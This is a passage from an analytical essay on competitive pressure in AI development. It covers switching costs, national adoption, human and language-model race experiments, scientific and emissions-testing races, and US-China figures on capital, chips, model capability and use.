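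Business customers often have more to lose by switching, because they build their software and routines around one model. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model what happens after such a customer commits. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding evidence of harm, so it monitors the product less. The seller is then less likely to face a penalty and does less to prevent harm, but it still produces the safety documents that buyers require. Burnat and Davidson call this combination *proxy compliance*.

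In the model's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing about it. The seller reduces this only to 37% when switching costs are high, but to 27% when they are low. Low switching costs combined with strong independent audits remove the harm entirely. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how switching costs can do damage in two stages. They first create racing pressure, because companies have a reason to hurry to win customers who will stay. The later effect is not racing pressure: companies have less reason to be careful because those customers can't easily leave.

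### Why national adoption has no finish

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed the main theory of why adoption matters to national power. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through its economy. The capacity to spread inventions matters most for a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving, has uses in many industries and requires further inventions in each of them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only as manufacturers reorganised their factories and developed new appliances.

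Ding's main historical case is the rise of the United States from 1870 to 1914. He argues that the country rose because it spread machine tools through almost every branch of industry, which let factories make interchangeable parts. This helped the American economy to grow faster than the British and German ones for decades. He rejects the view that the United States rose by dominating new industries such as electricity and chemicals. On his theory, AI will give the advantage to the country whose small businesses, hospitals and factories learn to use it well. Ding thought in 2024 that China was much weaker at adopting AI in this way than at building models, partly because its companies had been slow to adopt cloud computing.

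Diffusion has no point at which one country has won and the others may as well stop. New uses keep appearing as the technology improves, and a late adopter can copy those that worked elsewhere. If AI eventually raises output by 10% in two countries and one gets there five years later, the late one loses at most half a year's output in total. After that, both have the full 10%. The loss comes from the late country's own delay, not from the other country's success.

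A government may still care about its relative position. An economy that grew by 3% a year from 1870 to 1914 would have ended up 54% larger than one that started at the same size and grew by 2%. But this advantage builds up slowly. A month's delay would reduce the faster country's output by less than 0.1%, so it has little reason to skip a month-long test. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* reports Ding's advice that the United States concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to technology. This means training more AI engineers and helping smaller companies to use AI, neither of which requires laboratories to do less testing.

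The theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI may spread differently from machine tools. If AGI could itself do much of the work of diffusion, a lead in models might become a lead in adoption within a few years instead of decades.

### Military use, standards and exports

Armies compete more directly than hospitals do. If one army uses AI to find targets faster, its rival is less secure, and a country that loses a war may have no chance to catch up. Commanders may therefore deploy systems before testing them properly. Ding's theory doesn't cover this case. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that it was about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their essay.

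Technical standards can also create something like a finish line. If most of the world's hospitals adopt one country's format for exchanging data with AI systems, suppliers from elsewhere must adapt or stay out, and they may find it hard to replace the format later. The reward for being early is large, but being early doesn't always mean being careless. Hospitals have good reason to prefer a reliable standard, and firms can agree on a standard before they finish testing every product that will use it.

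In export markets, an American supplier may lose a contract to a Chinese one. Some analysts whom Ding criticises think competition in AI is mainly for shares of the world market. In this competition, as at home, the pressure on safety depends on the buyers. Suppliers have much more reason to be careful when a foreign ministry tests what it buys than when it buys the cheapest system. The people harmed by the cheapest system may also live far from the government that encouraged its sale.

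### Hurried adoption

A country can hurt itself by adopting AI too quickly even if no rival is pushing it. A hospital might use a chatbot to decide which patients to see first when nobody has tested it for that purpose. A company might let an agent read every employee's email and make payments when it needs access only to a calendar. This violates the security principle of *least privilege*, that each program should have only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an extreme case in which an agent controlling almost every consumer device destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

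They nevertheless see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into unsafe adoption, because accidents happen mainly in the country that adopts the AI. They compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, and local safety fears produced a backlash that held nuclear power back. The comparison is good but imperfect, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders and a faulty AI agent could do so much more easily.

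In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI haphazardly. Within months, the White House was calling for a "try-first" culture and China's State Council had set its targets for AI devices and agents. Targets like these can encourage officials to count installations instead of checking whether the systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that safety rules would be harder to make if adoption moved faster than regulators.

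This problem is easier to remedy than the one at the frontier, because one country can act alone. If Britain requires hospitals to test an AI system before using it on patients, British patients get most of the benefit, whereas a laboratory that tests its next model for longer may fall behind its rivals to protect people who will never pay it. The two problems can also compound each other. If a laboratory rushes out a poorly tested agent and millions of people immediately give it access to their email and bank accounts, the laboratory's haste and the users' haste both make the accident larger.

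## Experiments and evidence from races in other fields

The formal models assume that competitors work out what is best for them and do it, but real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Researchers have therefore put volunteers in small artificial races, and economists have studied older kinds of competition that have records of the quality of the work.

### Volunteers in an artificial race

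For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the researchers recruited strangers online, paired them up and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. The game is a short version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled:

- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see each other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
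- A round pays each player 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 units if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
- Whoever has taken more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie split the prize.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

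Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected each person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that person played. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people who signed up, and they chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.

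The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But this group may have differed in other ways, since it played months after the others and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

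The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, choosing Unsafe once carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. With a maximum of 60%, it raises them to about 103. The incentive to choose Unsafe once is therefore almost the same in both groups.

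After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people tended to choose Unsafe just after their rival did. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. In another, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

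The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. But after a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the player in front was somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again, according to the estimates. Averaged over all situations, position made no clear difference. Falling behind may still make people more likely to choose Unsafe, but a new experiment would have to test this before anyone relied on it.

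A more basic limitation is that every participant was competing for a prize that depended on finishing ahead, so the study cannot show how people would behave without a rival. Suppose a solitary player could collect the 100 units just by finishing, with rounds that paid 1 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, choosing Unsafe in one of nine rounds would earn one extra unit but lose about 7 on average through the risk of a setback, so a player who cared only about money would always choose Safe. Rivalry would explain very little of the 56% if real people playing alone still chose Unsafe half the time, from boredom or because they had misread the rules, and nearly all of it if they almost never chose Unsafe.

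The researchers also review earlier experiments that did vary the competition. Participants often took more risks when the winner took a larger share of the prize or when they were unlikely to win. But few of these experiments included a risky choice that both sped a player up and increased the danger later on.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported what happened when seven language models played this game against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

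| Player | Unsafe choices | How the player behaved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Mostly Safe at every level of risk |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Tended to follow the rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Mostly Unsafe at low risk, almost never at high risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear pattern |
| People | 56% | Tended to follow the rival's last move, but varied widely |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% | Unsafe less often as the risk rose |

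GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but did not play like them. The researchers used a program to group similar sequences of moves, and it found eleven groups. People's sequences appeared in all eleven and Claude Opus 5's in only two, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. Claude Opus 5's sharp response to risk is closer to theory than to human behaviour. In a simulation of players who tend to copy whoever earns more, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The same rise in risk made no difference to people.

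The researchers extended the game to three, four and five companies but tested only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five companies, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe much more often in these races than in the two-player game, but the payments and the length of the instructions had also changed, so the extra companies may not be the reason.

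Falling behind did seem to make GPT-5-nano choose Unsafe more often. In the larger races, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. This is probably because Unsafe choices put a company in front, so the leaders were mostly companies that had already been choosing Unsafe. The same problem affects the human results on race position.

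These results are not good evidence of how a company's board would behave. In the models that researchers tested this way, changing the executive's described attitude from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. But people's own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A model's choice in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than the pressure of competition.

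The models may not have understood the game either. In the researchers' comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that is not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A company's board also risks the company's money, takes legal advice and can spend weeks on a decision, while a model in this game has nothing to lose. The results would matter more directly if laboratories let AI agents decide when to release a product.

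### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on measures such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. This makes the field unusually useful for studying races, because quality can be measured independently of how interesting the protein is.

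Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures. Because they could not observe how much competition a team expected when it started work, they predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

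Two or more teams were racing for about 6% of the unpromising proteins and about 10% of the promising ones. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, on projects that typically took almost two years. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between a median structure and one at the 25th percentile.

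Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, which would lower quality without any rushing. Hill and Stein have several answers to this:

- Allowing for the size of the protein, which is a fair guide to its difficulty, reduces the gap in quality by only about 10%.
- The gap is still about half a standard deviation when they compare projects led by the same scientist. The difference in speed becomes too uncertain to rely on.
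- About a fifth of the structures came from publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else, so they had less reason to care about being first. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's promise in their work.
- In a survey of researchers from several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive an imagined project was. Researchers who read that it was very competitive expected to work faster and carry out fewer quality checks.

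The survey comes closest to the comparison missing from the experiment with volunteers, because it varies the competition itself, but it records only what people say they would do. The comparison with the publicly funded groups uses real work, though those groups also tended to study smaller and simpler proteins. Each source of evidence has a different weakness, and together the sources make a fairly strong case that competition lowered quality.

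Scientists lost less by coming second than their fear of losing might suggest. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%. If citations measured the whole reward, the advantage of winning would correspond to an enmity of about 0.2 in the basic race model. Two teams would then choose total safety if μ = 1.

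Scientists cut corners anyway, probably because rushed work still earns credit. A biologist who is first to publish a molecular structure usually keeps the credit even if the structure is imprecise, whereas a winner in the basic model loses the prize if the work fails. Even a small reward for speed can lower quality if the winner loses little by doing poor work.

It also matters who awards the credit and what they value. Other scientists can look up the quality scores in the database, yet promising structures had lower quality even among those published in the same journal. Publishing test results for AI models might likewise do little for safety if customers and investors could read the results but still cared mainly about which model came out first.

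The lasting damage to science was limited because later teams solved the structures of many of the same proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. This was wasteful, since improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971. If an AI laboratory rushed out a model that caused a catastrophe, it might not be able to repair the damage.

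The structures in the study date from 2018 or earlier, and the race has also changed since then. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what happened after July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures that the AI system AlphaFold2 had predicted without an experiment for each one.

### Garages that compete for lenient treatment

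Competition can lower standards even when nobody is in a hurry. Bennett et al. studied vehicle emissions tests done in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and most garages also sold repairs, which could be worth thousands of dollars a year per customer.

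Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times this effect.

Garages in busy areas might differ in other ways, so Bennett et al. checked whether the effect appeared only where competition should matter:

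| Comparison | Effect of nearby garages on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose tests are easier to fake | Up by about 0.25 points per nearby garage |
| Cars from 2001 or later, whose tests are harder to fake | Almost none |
| Luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages | Almost none |
| Garages in their first year | About four times as large as at established ones |

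This is good evidence that garages competed by cheating, although Bennett et al. inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observed it. The total effect is small. Earlier studies of an older kind of emissions test estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. One more car in a hundred passing when a garage gains a rival can explain only a little of that, so much of the leniency probably has other causes. The results might differ if garages could cut their prices instead of their standards.

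Garages had the same rivals and customers whether they tested older or newer cars. But the tests for newer cars were harder to manipulate, and competition had almost no effect on the results of those tests. A regulator may therefore be able to protect a safety standard without reducing competition, if it can make the test hard enough to fake.

Manufacturers may respond to competition in the same way as garages. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' real emissions with the competition they faced, measured partly by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. The research found more cheating where competition was stronger.

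### Competition that improves quality

Customers can also push quality up. Bennett et al. cite studies in which competition led supermarkets and car dealers to keep more stock, made services more punctual and improved health outcomes. They also cite studies that found the opposite for stock at factories and other retailers, so competition does not improve every kind of quality. But a shopper notices an empty shelf at once and can go elsewhere, which fits Tsoy's prediction that companies will spend more on safety when accidents cost them sales.

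| | Publishing protein structures | Testing car emissions | Running a supermarket or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rewards the competitor | Journals and other scientists | Drivers | Shoppers and patients |
| What they reward | Being first | A pass | Good service and good results |
| Who suffers from poor work | Later researchers | People who breathe the air | Mostly the customers |
| Effect of competition | Faster work of lower quality | More lenient tests | Often better quality |

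In a priority race, careful work takes time and so raises the risk of being beaten, which a common rule about timing would help with. Such a rule would not help with emissions tests, because a strict test takes no longer than a lenient one and a garage loses customers by giving honest results, however quickly it works.

An AI laboratory can be tempted both to skip tests in order to release a model first and to remove safeguards that annoy customers. A rule that slowed all the laboratories equally would weaken the first temptation but not the second, because customers who want fewer refusals will still want them after a delay.

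The garages also inspect cars rather than make them, so their closest counterparts in AI may be the outside organisations that test models. If laboratories can choose their own evaluators, a strict evaluator may lose work to a more lenient one. Something similar seems to have happened in finance. Companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and Bennett et al. cite evidence that these ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Some American states avoid this problem in car testing by running the stations themselves.

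## Economic data on capital, chips, model quality and use

An AI laboratory competes for capital, chips, users and the best model at the same time, and a setback in one of these competitions can change how hard it pushes in another. The figures for the United States and China, most of them from Chan and from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, are more uneven than they would be if one country led all four competitions and its leads grew and shrank together. Calling the four a single AI race can therefore mislead.

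| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending | About $650 billion in 2026, by four companies | Over $53 billion in three years, by Alibaba |
| Stock-market value, January 2026 | Tesla alone: $1.46 trillion | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi together: $1.22 trillion |
| AI chips | More powerful | About 1.25 million planned for 2026 by Huawei and Cambricon |
| Best public models, spring 2026 | Ahead | Behind by two months or by "several months or more" |
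| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 | 65% | 83% |
| Organisations using AI, March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

The American lead is enormous in capital and much smaller in model quality. In use, the leader depends on the survey.

### How far the figures can be trusted

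The four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times the roughly $18 billion a year that Alibaba planned. This comparison is a weaker measure of the gap between the two countries, because Alibaba is only one of several large Chinese investors. The Chinese state also invests, for example through a new $138 billion national venture capital fund for robotics and other technologies.

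Some spending figures include money that had not yet been spent. Chan (2026) takes the $650 billion from an estimate that the investment firm Bridgewater made in February, with most of the year still ahead. The testimony also gives $80 billion as the amount Microsoft spent in 2025, but its source is a Microsoft post from 3 January of that year, so this was largely a forecast. Graylin puts American commitments at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. These totals cover different companies and years, so the differences between them don't measure growth. If chips become 20% more expensive, a company can also spend 20% more without getting any more compute.

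Compute is harder to compare than money. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and Cambricon 500,000, but each is much less powerful than Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for some of this by wiring hundreds of chips together, though this uses more electricity. Chinese chips had about 41% of China's market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had over 90% before 2023. China therefore depends less on American chips than it did, but it may still have less compute than it would have had by buying from Nvidia.

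China has the advantage in electricity. Over four years it added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, while American companies complain of a shortage of power for data centres. But a data centre needs both chips and power, so China's spare electricity does not make up for its missing chips, and American companies cannot use spare chips in Virginia until they are connected to the grid.

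The surveys of use disagree partly because they count different things. In the 2024 survey, Chinese organisations were well ahead when asked whether they were using generative AI, but slightly more American organisations said they had fully implemented it. The 2025 survey covered whole regions, so its American figure includes Canada. In surveys of organisations, a company where one department has tried a chatbot and a company that has rebuilt its production line around AI may both say they use AI. Microsoft's figures from November 2025 count people instead. The United States is ahead per person in those figures, although China would still have about 150 million working-age users and the United States 58 million. Factory robots are easier to count, but a robot may not use AI.

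Other countries barely appear in these figures, partly because of how people assign companies to countries. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro as British because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. This makes Britain a leader in capability, even though an American company paid for the chips.

### Why estimates of the model gap differ

Graylin's "two to three months" and Chan's "several months or more" both date from spring 2026. The difference between them affects how long a slowdown Amodei's rule would allow.

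The estimates partly cover different skills. Chan sees a clear American lead in mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks that a model does on its own. Graylin points out that the best Chinese video generators outperform OpenAI's and Google's. He also relies on the finding that new Chinese models score within a few percent of American ones, but a few percent may represent a lot of progress or very little. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps, the way a thermometer measures temperature.

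A gap measured in months depends on the speed of progress as well as the difference in scores. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A Chinese model that is 12 points behind is a year behind if the best score rises by 12 points a year, but just over six months behind if it rises by 23. The faster pace could therefore have cut Graylin's earlier figure of 12 to 14 months to six or seven without any Chinese company getting closer in points. For the gap to shrink further, to two or three months, Chinese models must have gained in points or the analysts must have changed what they were measuring.

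A single release can also move the gap by months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the model delivered more than eight months' progress in two. A rival that kept to the usual pace over those two months would have fallen another six months behind, then made up some of the difference with its next release. The gap can narrow quickly too, as it did for Google. In August 2026, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described the company as trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Google's new model at 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model, which was seven months old. Google must have made most of that improvement internally before anyone outside could measure it.

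All these estimates compare public models, but the leading laboratories have better ones internally. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers. If American companies hold their models back for three months longer than Chinese companies do, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. The public gap matters to customers, but the models inside the laboratories matter more to anyone worried about a military advantage or a loss of control.

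### How closely the competitions are linked

Money buys chips, chips help produce better models, better models attract users, and users or a technical lead bring in more money. These links all exist, but some are much weaker than others, and they work differently in the two countries.

| Link | Among American companies | Among Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buys compute | Strong, after a delay | Weaker, because of export controls and limited chip production |
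| Compute produces capability | Moderate | Moderate, with efficiency and copying as partial substitutes |
| Capability wins users | Strong where users can switch easily and care about quality | Weaker, because low prices win many users |
| Revenue or a lead attracts capital | Strong, but mostly through expectations | Weaker, because competition keeps profits low |

An American company with enough money can usually get chips, though it may have to order years ahead and then wait for electricity. A Chinese company cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and by the spring the American commerce secretary's remarks suggested that China had not bought any of the H200s that the US government now allowed. Chinese chipmakers also lack the most advanced manufacturing machines, and the older ones they use waste more of each batch, which raises the cost per chip. They hope to increase their output of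 advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, but until then extra money buys less compute in China than in the United States.

### How much compute contributes to capability

By Graylin's figures, China's models caught up with American ones even as the United States tightened its export controls. If compute determined capability, they should have fallen further behind. Chan attributes their progress to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models, among other things. Some of these are ways of using somebody else's compute, so China's progress is not evidence that compute is unimportant.

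Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, a company at the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures for the *pretraining loss* of its models since 2023. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, and the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards does not affect it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms.

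Two comparisons show how capability can rise without better pretraining:

- Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining, but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

The comparisons are rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the models were tested under different conditions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so that compute doesn't support the idea that the best models need the largest training runs. A reply in the same discussion fairly points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's very largest models having used more than 10²⁶.

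IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, which laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons. So Anthropic's results may not apply to Google or DeepSeek.

The final training run is also only a part of what a laboratory does with its chips. Researchers run many experiments to find out which ideas work, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

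software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a laboratory doubles its research compute but not its research labour, which includes work done by AI, it progresses about 37% faster. With ten times the compute, it progresses 2.8 times as fast. A richer laboratory therefore has an advantage, but it is much smaller than its lead in spending, and a poorer rival can make up some of the difference with better researchers.

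The formula also affects how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the increase in the speed of Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

Separating compute from algorithms is difficult because many algorithms help only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with few chips might test this method and reject it. The laboratory that discovered the method's value would report an algorithmic advance, though the discovery required a great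 deal of compute.

Google's experience suggests a stronger role for compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI has automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company credited Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu later told The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

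Anthropic's research may be speeding up more than Google's. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If so, having the best model can help a company extend its lead, and it needs a smaller compute advantage to stay ahead.

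Google also shows that money does not guarantee first place. It expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026, more than Anthropic has raised in total, but was still behind for part of the year.

### Chips for customers and chips for research

According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and development as on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If it doubled the compute for those customers without buying more, it would have to give up a quarter of its research compute. Software progress would then slow by about 12%, according to the formula above. Success in the adoption competition can therefore hold a laboratory back in the capability competition until it gets more chips.

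Anthropic now publishes measurements of how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the numbers would probably change if laboratories coordinated to slow down. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Comparable figures from Anthropic's rivals would show whether laboratories move chips into research when a competitor pulls ahead.

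The data on capital, chips, test scores and users provide little information about safety, because none of them measures how careful companies are. Research compute can double while the number of safety tests stays the same, and a company can delay a release for months without changing its spending on chips.

### What wins users

Programmers switch models quickly when a better one appears. Graylin cites figures from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. Business customers seem to care about quality too, judging by Anthropic's slower third quarter.

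But the best model can cost far more than one that is nearly as good. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and cost $3.26 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 and cost about 74 cents. Giving up that one point saves a customer more than three quarters of the price, and many customers evidently don't need the best model. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. Graylin says that new Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, and that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, so its rankings leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

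A well-funded company can also win users by charging less, even if its model is no better. Google launched Argon at half price, which cut the cost per task from $3.98 to $1.99, less than the equally capable Astra costs. A company with less money would find it harder to give up half its revenue on each task.

At the national level, the link between capability and use is weaker still. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, although few people would call it the world's most capable model. CSIS adds that American companies increasingly use Chinese models, so some of the adoption recorded as American in surveys is also a Chinese success. Building the best model is neither necessary for a country to put AI to use nor enough to ensure that its hospitals use it.

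### What attracts capital

Investors pay mostly for what they expect AI to earn later. In August 2026, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said AI revenue did not yet support the industry's capital spending. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注，核心押注"递归自我改进* that he warned of an "air pocket", in which companies have built the data centres but the revenue has not arrived. Sekhon said the main reason for investing was *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that can build better versions of itself.

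An investor who believes this will fund a lead in capability before any customer pays for it. A laboratory that falls behind then risks more than this year's sales, because investors may conclude that another laboratory will reach self-improvement first. Funding therefore depends more on capability than it would through revenue alone, and is more sensitive to rumours about unreleased models.

The link is weaker in China. Chinese government support usually goes to whole industries, so many companies enter and compete away each other's profits. CSIS gives the example of electric vehicles, where total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024 although the industry was otherwise a great success. Investors also don't know how long support will last, since about a third of industries receive it for only one year. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the big Chinese technology companies grew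 in value almost 3.5 times as fast as the American ones, yet four of them together were still worth less than Tesla. Some still raise money from Americans, such as Alibaba and Baidu, which both have shares listed in New York.

### When weak revenue makes a laboratory hurry

OpenAI has an enormous number of users but loses money. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), The Next Web reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI thus spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Radar Digital mentions a forecast that the company will use up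 $45 billion in cash, about what it would lose in a year at the third quarter's rate.

Losses on this scale can make a delay much more expensive. Suppose a laboratory has $30 billion in the bank and loses $11 billion a quarter. Its money will last about eight months, and three more months of safety testing before its next model would use more than a third of that time. If it lost $3 billion a quarter, the money would last two and a half years, and the same delay would use a tenth of that time. The laboratory with larger losses has more reason to release early, even if both have the same model and the same rivals.

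This is racing pressure only to the extent that rivals cause it, for example because customers would leave for another company's better model or investors will fund only the leader. A rule that delayed every laboratory by three months would keep customers from switching during the delay, but OpenAI would still have to pay its bills.

Weak revenue can also slow a laboratory down, by leading it to cancel an expensive training run or move chips from research to paying customers. Which effect is stronger depends on whether managers expect the next model to bring in money quickly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety, so its losses did not force it to release every model it had ready.

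Losing in other competitions can have similar effects. Chinese laboratories responded to their shortage of compute by releasing free models, which put more pressure on American companies' prices. Google responded to its weak position in capability with a better model and a discount, and it plans to spend even more on data centres next year. In each case, a setback in one competition led to more effort in another, though these examples don't show that anyone took less care over safety.

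### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. This left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Shares in chip companies fell further. 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

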